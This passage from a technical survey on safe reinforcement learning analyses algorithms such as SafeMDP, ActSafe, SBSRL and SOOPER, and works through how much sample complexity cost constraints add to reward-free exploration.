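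The proof allows the estimated cost to change by up to about (KH)^H times the change in λ. Halving the interval about H log₂(KH) times is enough to offset this, or roughly 500 times for a million episodes of 20 steps. The computing time is therefore polynomial in d, H and A. Estimation errors may make the estimated cost rise with λ in places, but the agent remains safe because it plays only policies that have passed the test.

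The search relies on λ being a single number. With several constraints, λ becomes a vector. Kitamura and colleagues leave that case open, along with the case where an adversary chooses the starting states.

### What a reward-free version would need

OPSE-LCMDP, like the online algorithm of Liu and colleagues, uses the known reward to decide where to explore. To make it reward-free, one could replace the optimistic reward with the agent's uncertainty, as Wang and colleagues do. The safety argument would still apply if the confidence intervals hold for these changing artificial rewards. Because the features are known, the agent would not need random actions.

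It would also be necessary to show that safe exploration provides enough data about every policy, including unsafe ones that a later constraint might allow. A mixing argument like the one for SWEET suggests that this is possible. Let u be the highest expected total cost bonus of any policy that passes the pessimistic test. Take any other policy, with a total bonus of x and an expected cost that exceeds the limit by e. A mixture with the safe policy that gives it a weight of κ/(κ + 2e + 4x) passes the test. Its bonus is at least that fraction of x, but cannot exceed u. Once u is below κ/8, it follows that

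x ≤ 2u(1 + 2e/κ).

For a truly safe policy, x is at most 2u. With κ = 4 and an excess of 15, x is at most 17u.

If the agent could always play the most uncertain policy that passes the test, u would fall to a given level about as fast as in unconstrained exploration. For relaxed feasibility, this suggests a bound of order d³H⁴/ε², multiplied by up to (H/κ)² for the unsafe policies. Strict feasibility would add a factor that depends on the margin of the new constraint, as in the tabular case.

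Turning this estimate into a theorem would require a proof that the softmax search finds a nearly maximal uncertainty. The current proof compares the agent only with the best safe policy for one reward. The agent would also need a stopping rule it can evaluate without listing the states, and a planning method whose confidence intervals hold for every linear reward and cost at once.

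## Continuous environments with smooth dynamics

The angles and speeds of a robot's joints vary continuously, so the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, and counting visits to each state is useless. Linear features solve this problem only if a designer can supply them. It is more flexible to assume smoothness, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results. The agent can then use measurements from one state to judge the safety of nearby states, and extend a small safe region step by step.

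### Error bars at unvisited points

The usual model for a smooth unknown function is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(z, z′) describes how strongly the function's values at z and z′ are correlated, and the correlation usually falls with distance. After noisy measurements, the model gives a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) at every point, including points the agent has never visited.

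Suppose the standard deviation is 1 before any data and the measurement noise has standard deviation 0.1. After one measurement, the standard deviation falls to about 0.17 at a point whose correlation with the measured point is 0.99, and to about 0.45 where the correlation is 0.9. It stays at 1 where the correlation is zero. In a tabular model, it would stay at 1 everywhere except at the measured point.

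The safety proofs treat the true function as fixed and require a known bound B on its norm, a measure of roughness relative to the kernel. With high probability, the function then lies within βσ(z) of the mean at every point z, where β depends on B and the amount of data. The user must choose the kernel and B in advance, and if the function is rougher than assumed, the error bars can be too narrow.

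In the sample bounds, the number of states gives way to the maximum information gain,

γₙ = max ½ log det(I + K/σ²),

where σ is the noise level, K is the matrix of kernel values between n measured points, and the maximum is over the choice of points. For SA unrelated state-action pairs, γₙ is of order SA, and for d linear features it is of order d, up to logarithms. For the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, it is of order (log n)^(D+1) in D dimensions. With a million measurements and no constants, this is about 36,000 for D = 3. For D = 10 it is about 3 trillion, far more than the number of measurements, so the bound is useless.

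### Expanding a set of safe states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) applies this idea to an agent that knows its transitions but not which states are safe. The environment has finitely many states and deterministic transitions. Each state has an unknown safety value, and the agent must visit only states where this value is at least h, which is a step-wise constraint with the sign reversed. The agent starts in a set of states it knows are safe, and it can move between them without leaving the set.

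Their algorithm, SafeMDP, also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the safety value can change with distance. If L is 0.1 per metre and the lowest plausible value at some state is h + 0.3, every state within 3 metres is safe. SafeMDP repeats the following steps:

1. Find all states whose safety follows from the current error bars and L.
2. Keep those that the agent can reach in one move from the previous safe set and from which it can return to that set through safe states.
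3. Among the states kept, find those where a favourable measurement would prove further states safe.
4. Travel to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path and measure there.

The return condition excludes safe states with no safe way out, much as SRF-UCRL excludes potentially unsafe states. SafeMDP is given the transitions, so it can exclude a state with no safe way out before the agent has tried any action there.

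With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state. It also finds every state that an agent could prove safe, reach and leave if it knew the safety values in its current safe set to within ε and kept expanding from there. A safe area behind a dangerous strip is not part of this guarantee. The number of measurements t is at most the smallest t that satisfies

t/(βₜγₜ) ≥ 8R/(ε² log(1 + 1/σ²)),

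where R is the number of states the agent could certify with perfect measurements. Here βₜ is the square of the width factor, so the error bars are √βₜ standard deviations wide on each side. The number of states has not disappeared entirely, because the safe set can grow up to R times, and each time the agent may have to narrow its error bars again. The bound also leaves out the moves between measurements.

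Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre terrain model of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that a rover could not leave. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the safety limit at 25°. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. Without step 3, the rover stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck, and without the safety test, it tried to cross the edge of the crater.

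The guarantee did not cover this run because β was fixed at 2, which makes the error bars about 1.4 standard deviations wide. With δ = 0.01, the theorem's formula, βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ), would make them more than 600 standard deviations wide after 525 measurements. The kernel also had to be tuned to get both safety and useful exploration.

### From safe states to safe policies

When the transitions are unknown too, the agent cannot plan a safe path in advance, so it has to judge whole policies. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) does this for a constraint on expected cost. The next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, where f is unknown. The agent knows the cost function and a set of policies that meet the limit τ. Both f and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, with constants L_f and L_c, and every policy is a continuous function from states to actions.

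After each episode, a Gaussian process gives error bars for f. A model is plausible if it has stayed within the error bars after every episode so far. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its highest expected cost under any plausible model. ActSafe adds a policy π to the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

pessimistic cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ τ.

D bounds how much the cost of π can exceed that of π′. If the two policies choose actions a distance u apart in some state, the cost of that step differs by at most L_c·u. The distribution of the next state shifts by at most L_f·u/σ, and the remaining steps can then have a total cost of up to HC_max, where C_max is the highest cost per step. D is the expected total of these two amounts over an episode, with each amount capped.

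This expectation is over the states that π′ visits in the real environment, which the agent does not know, so it cannot compute D exactly. Using the largest difference u over all states instead would preserve safety, but the set would grow more slowly.

The set of certified policies can grow slowly in any case. With 20 steps, costs of up to 1 per step, L_c = L_f = 1 and σ = 0.1, D is 4,020u for two policies that differ by u in every state. A policy whose pessimistic cost is 2 below the limit can therefore be used to certify only policies within about 0.0005 of it. Changing every action by 1 would take about 2,000 expansions, even if the gap of 2 never shrank.

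As in SWEET, the agent explores by playing the most uncertain policy in the safe set. Here a policy's uncertainty is the expected sum of the model's standard deviations over an episode, under the plausible model that maximizes this sum. Playing this policy narrows the error bars along the trajectories of safe policies, which lowers their pessimistic costs and lets the safe set grow. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent receives the reward function and picks the safe policy with the highest worst-case reward.

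### The sample bound for ActSafe

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent plays meets the limit on expected cost. Exploration can stop after the smallest number of episodes n that satisfies

n/(γₙβₙ⁴) ≥ (m + 1) · H⁶C⁴d_s σ₀² / (ε² log(1 + σ₀²/σ²)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the number of expansions the guarantee allows for, and H is the number of steps per episode. (As and colleagues write H for the expansions and T for the steps.)
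- d_s is the number of state dimensions, and σ₀ is the model's standard deviation before any data.
- C is (1 + √d_s) · max{C_max, R_max, σ₀}/σ, where R_max is the highest reward per step.
- βₙ is the width of the error bars in standard deviations, and it grows as δ shrinks.
- ε is both the permitted loss of reward and the gap that each expansion must leave below the limit.

The theorem in the main text leaves out the division by σ in C, but the proof needs it. Since C appears to the fourth power, this changes the bound by a factor of 10,000 when σ = 0.1.

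The factor m + 1 comes from learning in batches. One batch of episodes makes the model accurate enough on the current safe set for one expansion, and a last batch makes it accurate on the final set. The factor H⁶ comes from the error in a policy's cost, which is at most of order H³/√n, so n must grow as H⁶ to keep this bound fixed. With 20 steps, two state dimensions, σ = 0.1, ε = 1, and σ₀, C_max and R_max all equal to 1, the right-hand side is about 9 trillion × (m + 1).

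Such an n may not exist. βₙ² typically grows at least as fast as γₙ, so n has to exceed a multiple of γₙ³. For Matérn kernels, which suit rougher functions, γₙ grows roughly like n^(D/(2ν + D)), where ν describes the smoothness and D is the total number of state and action dimensions. γₙ³ therefore grows more slowly than n only if ν is greater than D. With ν = 5/2, a common choice, this condition fails when D is 3 or more.

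### Which policy ActSafe competes with

The final policy's reward is within ε of the best reward in the set of initial safe policies and policies reachable from them in at most m expansions. In each expansion, the old policy's true cost plus D must be at most τ − ε. The best safe policy overall may be outside this set, either because reaching it takes more than m expansions or because no chain of sufficiently safe policies leads to it.

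If the initial policy's cost is within ε of the limit, the set of policies known to be safe cannot expand. The theorem still holds, but the agent only learns to choose well among the policies it already knew to be safe. SWEET needs no chain because it mixes unsafe policies with the baseline, but ActSafe cannot do this because its policies are deterministic.

### What the experiments ran

The idealised algorithm has to search over all policies and all plausible models, which is impractical in continuous environments. The practical version drops the distance D and accepts a policy if its estimated worst-case cost is within the limit. As and colleagues justify this by stating that every such policy also belongs to the original safe set, which is not true in general because a policy can pass the test while being far from every policy in that set. The simpler test is still safe if the error bars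 are valid and the maximisation is exact, because the true environment is then one of the plausible models.

The ActSafe experiments closest to the theory used two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The agent explored for ten episodes without a reward, then used the learned model to plan for a new reward. To approximate the worst case, the planner simulated several trajectories and took the one with the highest cost. ActSafe had no cost during exploration. A version that used only the mean model violated the constraints, as did OPAX, an exploration method that ignores safety. Both earned more reward than ActSafe afterwards.

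The version for tasks in which the agent sees only camera images replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and uses the disagreement between the networks as the measure of uncertainty. The agent adds a hand-picked multiple of this disagreement to the cost. No theorem covers this version. For the first 200,000 of the 5 million training steps (4%, or 200 episodes of 1,000 steps), the agent collects data without any constraint.

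After this period, ActSafe violated the cost limit far less than three other algorithms on the Safety-Gym navigation tasks, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. In sparse-reward versions of the tasks, ActSafe clearly outperformed an agent that explored only for reward. These runs were only partly reward-free, because ActSafe kept learning after the exploration phase, using the reward.

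In a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, ActSafe learned a good policy after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. ActSafe's safety constraint kept it in a smaller part of the environment, which happened to contain the rewards. A safety constraint can therefore reduce the data an agent needs, provided that the agent only has to plan within that constraint.

### Testing a policy on sampled models

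*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search over all plausible models with a finite number of samples. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws M functions from the Gaussian process before the first episode and clips them to the error bars as data arrive. A policy passes if its expected cost is far enough below the limit in every sample.

With enough samples, at least one is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The agent lowers the limit by ζ√d_s · H²C_max/σ to cover the remaining difference. SBSRL requires a good prior model rather than a set of safe policies. The model must be good enough to certify at least one policy as safe, with a margin, under every function that the prior allows.

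The number of samples in the theorem is enormous. With 20 steps, four state dimensions, σ = 0.1, costs of up to 1 per step and a margin of 2, ζ has to be below 0.00025. A sufficient number is about

M ≈ log(1/δ) · exp[d_s(B²/2 + φ(ζ))],

where e^(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random function from the process stays within ζ of zero everywhere. If its standard deviation is 1, it does so even at a single point with a probability of only about 0.0002, so φ is at least 8.5. For B = 2 and δ = 0.01, M is then at least 9 × 10¹⁸. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

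SBSRL uses a known reward during exploration. In each episode, it plays the policy with the highest reward under the mean model, chosen from the certified policies whose expected total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Exploration ends when no certified policy exceeds the threshold, which takes on the order of γ³/ε² episodes, where γ is the information gain from all the steps so far. Vignola and colleagues assume that γ³ grows more slowly than the amount of data.

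The returned policy's reward is within ε of the best reward in a connected set of safe policies. Each policy in this set is linked by a continuous path to a policy certified at the start, and every policy on the path has a true cost at least ξ below the limit. Here ξ is slightly larger than ε plus the reduction for sampling. Unlike ActSafe's guarantee, this one does not depend on the number of expansions.

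In the pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode across five runs, while a version that tested policies only on the mean model violated it. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first.

Vignola and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled car to drive around an obstacle of tyres. They replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks and used recorded drives as prior data. Over three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit. Costs during training were higher when the agent used only the average prediction.

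### Switching to a safe policy during an episode

ActSafe and SBSRL certify a policy before the episode starts. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), instead checks each action during the episode. It starts with a safe prior policy, which might come from recorded data or a simulator. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. If the sum is below τ, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the prior policy.

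For example, if the cost limit is 5 and the agent has incurred a cost of 3 so far, it takes an action whose future cost is pessimistically estimated at 1.5 and rejects one estimated at 2.5. The agent can therefore try an unfamiliar policy without certifying the entire policy as safe.

The assumption about the prior policy is stronger than the one about a baseline policy. The prior policy's expected future cost must be no higher than that of the best safe policy from every state, not only from the states it usually visits.

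Wendl and colleagues' rule can let a policy exceed the limit on expected cost, although they state that every episode's policy meets it with high probability. Suppose the limit is 1.01, the agent knows the environment exactly, and the prior policy has no avoidable cost. An action leads with equal probability to a harmless state or to one where a cost of 2 is unavoidable. Its expected cost is 1, so the rule allows it. In the harmless state, the agent has incurred no cost, so the rule also allows an action with a cost of 1. Without discounting, the expected total is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, which is above the limit.

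The excess arises because the agent uses up whatever remains below the limit in lucky episodes, even though unlucky ones have already exceeded it. A fixed allowance would prevent this. The agent would start with the difference between τ and the prior policy's expected cost, then subtract the expected extra cost of each departure from that policy. In the example, the first action would use 1 of the 1.01 available, so the agent could not take the second.

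SOOPER learns from episodes simulated in its model. Each episode ends where the agent would switch to the prior policy, with a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what that policy would earn, so the agent learns to avoid the switch whenever it can safely earn more. Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on cumulative regret for a given reward, and criticise ActSafe because it may perform poorly during its reward-free phase. On simulated benchmarks, SOOPER was safer and earned more than the algorithms they compared it with. They also tested it on a physical robot.

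### Feasible policies without a model

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove a different type of guarantee for an agent that has no model of its environment. It starts with a policy that meets every constraint by a known margin and improves the policy's parameters in small steps. The objective is

expected reward + η · Σ log(gap below each limit),

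where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as a gap closes, which pushes the policy away from the boundary. The agent also limits the size of each step according to its estimates of the gaps and how quickly they change. With high probability, every policy along the way satisfies the constraints.

Reaching a loss of order ε takes about 1/ε⁶ samples, because η has to be of order ε and the algorithm takes about 1/η² steps with about 1/η⁴ trajectories each. A step needs that many trajectories to estimate the logarithm's slope accurately enough near the boundary, where the gap can be as small as a multiple of η. The bound also contains (1 − γ)^(−22) for a single constraint, where γ is the discount factor. This is 10²² for γ = 0.9.

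A comparable method that guarantees zero violation only on average needs about 1/ε⁴ samples. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the difference to safe exploration, but leave open whether another algorithm could avoid it. In finite environments, model-based algorithms such as DOPE can avoid it. DOPE's regret bound implies that its average loss falls to ε after about 1/ε² episodes.

The method does not deliberately expand a safe set. Such a greedy search may settle on a poor policy, according to As and colleagues. Ni and Kamgarpour rule this out, up to an error that more data do not remove, by assuming that the policies stay random enough to explore and that the policy class is rich enough. Softmax policies violate the first assumption as they become deterministic, so the designer has to restrict their parameters.

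### When the reward is unknown

SOOPER and the method of Ni and Kamgarpour use the reward to decide what data to collect, and their guarantees cover only that reward. SafeMDP needs no reward. Once the agent has found the safe states, it can plan within them for any reward without further data, because it knows the transitions.

ActSafe also covers the reward-free case, although its theorem is stated for a single reward function. Exploration does not use that function, and the final error bars bound the error for every reward of at most R_max per step.

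SBSRL could probably be made reward-free with almost no change. Its stopping rule depends only on uncertainty, and when exploration ends, the mean model predicts every certified policy's total reward to within about ε/2 for any bounded reward function. An operator could set the reward to zero during exploration and supply the real one afterwards.

| Algorithm | Known at the start | The result is compared with | Covers an unknown reward |
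|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | transitions and a set of safe states | all states it could certify and leave again | yes |
| ActSafe | a set of safe policies | the best policy within m expansions | yes |
| SBSRL | a prior model that certifies a policy | the best policy in a connected safe set | not as stated |
| SOOPER | a prior policy with low cost from every state | the best safe policy | no |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | a safe policy with a known margin | the best safe policy, up to the error of the policy class | no |

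If a new constraint is given along with the reward, ActSafe can enforce it when choosing among the policies it certified during exploration, since its model is accurate for those policies. The theorem does not bound the model's error for policies that the new constraint permits but the original one did not, and the best of these may be much better than any policy the agent can certify.

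## How many samples safety costs

Huang and colleagues claim in their paper's title that safe exploration needs nearly no additional samples. Their theorem supports this if the environment and the cost limit stay fixed and only the required accuracy ε changes. If the limit is tightened, the number of episodes in the theorem can grow by a factor of 10,000 or more.

### What stays the same

In environments with finitely many states, the SWEET bound has the same powers of S, A and ε as the bound for unconstrained reward-free exploration. Halving ε or doubling the number of states multiplies both bounds by four. The published bounds also have the same power of H, although the SWEET proof drops one factor of H. Huang and colleagues treat the margins Δ and κ as constants because neither changes with ε.

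A safety constraint can make the required number of episodes grow faster as ε shrinks, so it was not obvious in advance that the dependence on ε would stay the same. Huang and colleagues mention C-UCRL, an earlier algorithm with zero violation whose regret over N episodes grows as N^(3/4), even though the agent knows the transitions. Its average loss per episode falls only as N^(−1/4), so reaching a loss of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 million episodes. With regret that grows as √N, it takes about 10,000. SWEET avoids this faster growth in episodes, which would outweigh any constant factor for small enough ε.

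Huang and colleagues also write that their algorithms sometimes outperform unconstrained ones. This claim refers to their low-rank bound without a constraint. The improvement comes from how the algorithm explores, so it is not evidence that safety adds few samples.

### Putting numbers into the bound

In finite environments where an episode's total reward and total cost are at most 1, the leading term of SWEET's sample-complexity bound is the unconstrained bound times 1/Δ² if the constraint applies only during exploration. If the final policy must also satisfy a new constraint, the factor is 1/(Δ²Δ_min²). The table assumes that both constraints have the same margin and omits constant factors.

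| Margin | Unconstrained planning | Constrained planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Strict limits leave small margins, because costs are never negative and the margin Δ therefore cannot exceed the threshold τ. If an operator tolerates an accident in one of every thousand episodes, the margin is at most 0.001 and the factor is at least a million, even if planning is unconstrained.

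Requiring strict feasibility introduces the factor 1/Δ_min², which Vaswani and colleagues showed to be unavoidable. If the final policy may exceed its limit by ε, only the factor 1/Δ² remains.

For larger values of ε, the bound is worse than the table shows, because the theorem requires the remaining uncertainty 𝔘 to be at most κ/16 however little accuracy the later task needs. With ε = 0.1 and no constraint in planning, an uncertainty of 0.05 would be enough for the task. But if κ is 0.1, the theorem requires 0.00625, which is 8 times smaller and so takes 64 times as many episodes. With Δ = 0.1, the total factor is then 6,400 instead of 100.

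The same requirement makes the theorem's separate term for replaying the baseline redundant. Since 𝔘 is at most κ/16, the main term is at least 256 times as large as the baseline term, ignoring the constants in front of the two terms. A small κ therefore raises the bound only by lowering 𝔘.

The ratios are more informative than the episode counts. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula in the proof gives about 10¹⁹ episodes without any constraint.

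The ratios in the table compare two upper bounds. For unconstrained exploration, Ridel and Cohen proved that no algorithm can do much better than the best known bound. Apart from the missing factor of H, the ratios are therefore upper limits on how many times more samples safe exploration needs.

### A lower bound from one costly room

An example, which does not come from a published paper, shows that some increase is unavoidable. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses whether to enter a room, where it would stay until the episode ends. Entering costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the limit τ is 0.1. The agent knows all this and only has to learn the transitions inside the room.

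Suppose the room contains one of the hard environments from Ridel and Cohen's lower bound. Let N be the number of visits an agent needs before it can plan well for any reward inside. An unrestricted agent enters in every episode, so it needs N episodes. A policy's expected cost equals its probability of entering, so a safe agent can enter in at most 10% of episodes on average. The other episodes provide no information about the room, so the safe agent needs about 10N episodes.

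A zero-violation guarantee may fail with probability δ, and if it does, the agent could enter every time. Allowing for this changes the factor from 10 to 1/(0.1 + δ), which is 9.1 for δ = 0.01.

Staying outside has zero safety cost, so the margin Δ is 0.1 and the factor of 10 equals 1/Δ. The factor depends on the safety cost of entering the room. If that cost were 0.2, the agent could enter half the time and would need twice as many episodes as an unrestricted agent.

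The constraint does not reduce the total harm in this example. Both agents enter the room N times, but the safe one spreads its visits over ten times as many episodes. This may be what an operator wants if the constraint limits power consumption, but if each visit injures someone, the constraint only delays the injuries.

SWEET itself would explore for about 100N episodes here, again ignoring constants. After 10N episodes, the agent has visited the room N times and has learned as much about it as an unrestricted agent does in N episodes. But SWEET checks only certified policies, which enter the room at most one time in ten, and requires their uncertainty to be ten times lower than it would require without a constraint. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so meeting this requirement takes 100 times as many episodes.

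### The same room under different limits

If the final policy must also keep its expected cost to 0.1, it can enter the room in at most one episode in ten. An error in the room's predicted value then has at most a tenth of the effect on the policy's predicted value, so the agent can accept errors ten times as large. This takes N/100 visits instead of N. At one visit every ten episodes, the agent needs N/10 episodes.

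In general, if the agent can enter in a fraction q of episodes while exploring and the final policy can enter in a fraction p, the agent needs about Np²/q episodes.

| During exploration, the agent may enter | The final policy may enter | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| always | always | N |
| in 10% of episodes | always | 10N |
| always | in 10% of episodes | N/100 |
| in 10% of episodes | in 10% of episodes | N/10 |
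| never | always | impossible |
| never | never | 0 |

An agent with limited exploration needs N/10 episodes to prepare for the constrained task, while an unrestricted agent needs only N/100. The limit multiplies the number of episodes by 10 whether or not the task is constrained. N/10 is still 90% fewer than N because the constrained task is easier and requires less information about the room.

The calculation assumes the agent knows the cost of entering the room and can control how often it enters. If it had to learn from data how often an action leads into the room, strict feasibility would add its own factor to the number of samples needed. The error allowed inside the room, 10ε, must also be small enough for the lower bound to apply.

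A step-wise constraint with a threshold below 1 forbids the room altogether, so the last two rows of the table apply to an agent that knows the costs. If the reward in a later task is in the room, the agent can't prepare for that task in any number of episodes. If the ban also applies to the later task, the agent doesn't need to know the room and saves all N visits. ActSafe's faster learning in the cart-and-pole task was a smaller saving of this kind.

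SRF-UCRL, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, is not given the costs, so the agent has to enter the room to learn that the room is unsafe. The room's cost exceeds the step-wise threshold of 0.1 by 0.9, so by the earlier calculation with L = 16, the agent flags the room after at most about 160 visits. It keeps the data from those visits, but for small ε the visits are far fewer than N.

### Coverage by safe policies

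The room example shows that a factor of 1/Δ is sometimes necessary. An extension of Ridel and Cohen's coverage argument suggests that a factor of about this size is also sufficient. Their ideal exploration policy is the one whose occupancy measure μ maximises the sum of log μ(s, a, h) among all valid occupancy measures. Let μ_s be the maximiser among those with expected cost at most τ.

A limit on expected cost is linear, so this smaller set is also convex and the earlier argument works within it. For every safe policy π,

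Σ μ^π(s, a, h) / μ_s(s, a, h) ≤ SAH.

Unsafe policies are outside the set, but a mixture of an unsafe policy with the baseline can be inside it. The baseline costs at most τ − κ, and no policy costs more than 1. If the mixture gives the unsafe policy a weight of γ, its expected cost is at most γ + (1 − γ)(τ − κ). This equals τ when

γ = κ/(1 − τ + κ).

The mixture is then safe, so the inequality applies to it. Since γμ^π is part of the mixture's occupancy measure, it follows that for every policy π, safe or not,

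Σ μ^π(s, a, h) / μ_s(s, a, h) ≤ SAH/γ.

In the earlier environment with SAH = 800, setting τ = 0.3 and κ = 0.2 gives γ = 2/9 and a bound of 3,600 for unsafe policies. If some policy reaches a triple with probability 0.4, the best safe exploration policy reaches it with probability at least 0.00011, compared with 0.0005 without the constraint.

The baseline appears only in the proof, so the policy with the lowest cost can take its place. This replaces κ with Δ:

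γ = Δ/(1 − τ + Δ).

With Δ = 0.25, the bound falls to 3,040.

In the earlier estimate, the squared planning error is proportional to this sum of ratios divided by the number of episodes. If the sum is 1/γ times as large, the agent needs 1/γ times as many episodes for the same error. In this example, 1/γ is 3.8, whereas SWEET's factor of 1/Δ² is 16. When τ and Δ are both 0.1, the factors are 10 and 100.

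A small change to the room example shows that γ cannot be larger in general. If the total cost of an episode is τ − Δ outside the room, instead of 0, and 1 inside it, a safe agent can enter with probability at most Δ/(1 − τ + Δ), which equals γ.

For safe policies, the bound is SAH with or without the constraint. Safe exploration doesn't increase the worst-case number of samples over all environments of a given size, provided that the later task has the same limit as exploration and the final policy may exceed that limit by a small ε. The room is consistent with this, because N/10 is less than the N visits that an environment of the same size can require when it contains no costs.

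Like the unconstrained ideal, μ_s depends on transition probabilities the agent does not know. The inequality proves only that a good safe exploration policy exists.

### Exploring by coin toss

For expected-cost constraints, the agent can get the linear factor without finding μ_s. It can flip the weighted coin from the earlier example with τ = 0.3, which lands heads with probability γ = κ/(1 − τ + κ). After heads, the agent follows the policy that an unconstrained algorithm such as RF-Express would choose next, and passes the data to that algorithm. After tails, it plays the baseline.

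By the calculation above, the expected cost of every episode is at most τ, whatever the unconstrained algorithm does. That algorithm receives ordinary exploration data and finishes after its usual number of episodes, N. The whole procedure therefore takes about N/γ episodes, which is no more than N/κ because κ is at most τ.

If κ is much smaller than Δ, the agent can first look for a better baseline, as in the restart suggested for low-rank environments. With a new baseline whose cost is at least Δ/2 below the limit, the second stage takes at most 2N/Δ episodes.

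This scheme meets Huang and colleagues' definition of safety. Together with the room example, it shows that the right factor for unconstrained planning is about 1/Δ, up to constants, logarithms, and a first stage that does not depend on ε. The additional factor of 1/Δ in the SWEET bound comes from the algorithm and its analysis. The sharper mixing argument for SWEET's own uncertainty function led to the same conclusion. With margins of 0.1 in both exploration and planning, the factor by which safety multiplies the sample count falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

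With γ = 0.1, the coin makes the agent follow untested policies in about a million of 10 million episodes. SWEET tests each policy first, and the agent can then play any policy that passes in every episode. The coin limits harmless policies to the same share γ of episodes as dangerous ones. For a later task under the same limit, the coin therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/γ, a factor that the coverage inequality for safe policies shows to be unnecessary.

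### Lower bounds from related problems

No paper published by October 2026 appears to prove how the number of episodes in safe reward-free exploration must depend on Δ. The closest results concern agents that lose reward while they learn.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) shows that such an agent's regret must depend on the margin of the safest policy if its total violation over T episodes grows more slowly than √T. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a bound for agents with zero violation. If ρ is the margin of the safest policy and d is the margin of the baseline, the regret over T episodes is at least of order

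√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

and an algorithm called MA-OPS achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The losses in this problem can change from one episode to the next.

The first term means that the average loss falls to ε only after about 1/(ρ²ε²) episodes. With ρ = 0.1, this is 100 times the number for ρ = 1. The square arises as it did in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action. The agent can learn an expected cost only to within about 1/√T from T episodes. To be sure of staying within the limit, it must take safer actions, which have higher losses, with probability about 1/(ρ√T) in each episode.

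In reward-free exploration, the agent can take safer actions without losing reward, so this bound does not apply to the exploration phase. The same difficulty arises again in planning and produces the factor for strict feasibility. This is why one of the two squared factors in the SWEET bound is unavoidable and the other is not.

The two remaining factors can occur together. Suppose the room contains one of the hard environments of Vaswani and colleagues, and the later constraint assigns a high cost to staying outside, so the final policy has to enter. The agent then needs about 1/Δ_min² times as many visits as it would for relaxed feasibility, but it can still enter in only a fraction Δ of episodes. Together, these factors multiply the number of episodes by 1/(ΔΔ_min²), which is 1,000 when both margins are 0.1, the same as in the coin example. As in the case without limits on exploration,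 nobody has proved that a second factor of S is necessary.

Less is certain about the margin of the baseline. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) studies problems with a single step, where the agent chooses an action in each round and must satisfy a cost limit in every round. For T rounds, the paper proves that the regret is at least of order

max{d√T, (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)²},

where d is the number of features, r₀ is the reward of the baseline and τ − c₀ is its margin. With r₀ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.01, the constants in the theorem give a loss of at least 238 units of reward in a long enough run. If the margin is as small as 1/√T, the regret grows in proportion to T, so the agent does not learn to perform well within the T rounds. The paper leaves open whether the square on the margin is optimal. In the 2026 bound for changing losses, the corresponding term is 1/(dρ), where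 d is again the baseline's margin. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this is 1,000, whereas 1/d² would be 10,000.

Upper bounds for problems with many steps still contain the factor 1/κ². In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024), the agent plays only the baseline for a fixed initial period, which adds regret of order H⁴S²A/κ² when costs are at most 1 per step. An episode can lose at most H of reward, so the period lasts about H³S²A/κ² episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and κ = 4, this is 200,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. DOPE needs H times as many. An agent that tosses a coin does not need such a period, because it collects new data from the start.

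### When safe data reveal what unsafe actions do

*Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) counts samples instead of lost reward. The agent has to find the best of several actions while satisfying, in every round, a safety constraint that depends linearly on an unknown vector. The constraint forces the agent into an initial exploration phase, which adds a term to the number of samples.

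A linear model can reduce the number of samples that safety requires because the agent can learn about a dangerous action without taking it. In the room example, only visits to the room provide information about it. In a linear MDP with known features, suppose that an action inside the room has features (0.7, 0.3), and that two safe actions outside have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). After n attempts at each safe action, the variance of the prediction for the action inside the room is proportional to (0.7² + 0.3²)/n = 0.58/n, which is lower than n visits to the room would give. Because the agent does not need to enter the room, the factor of 10 disappears for this part of the environment.

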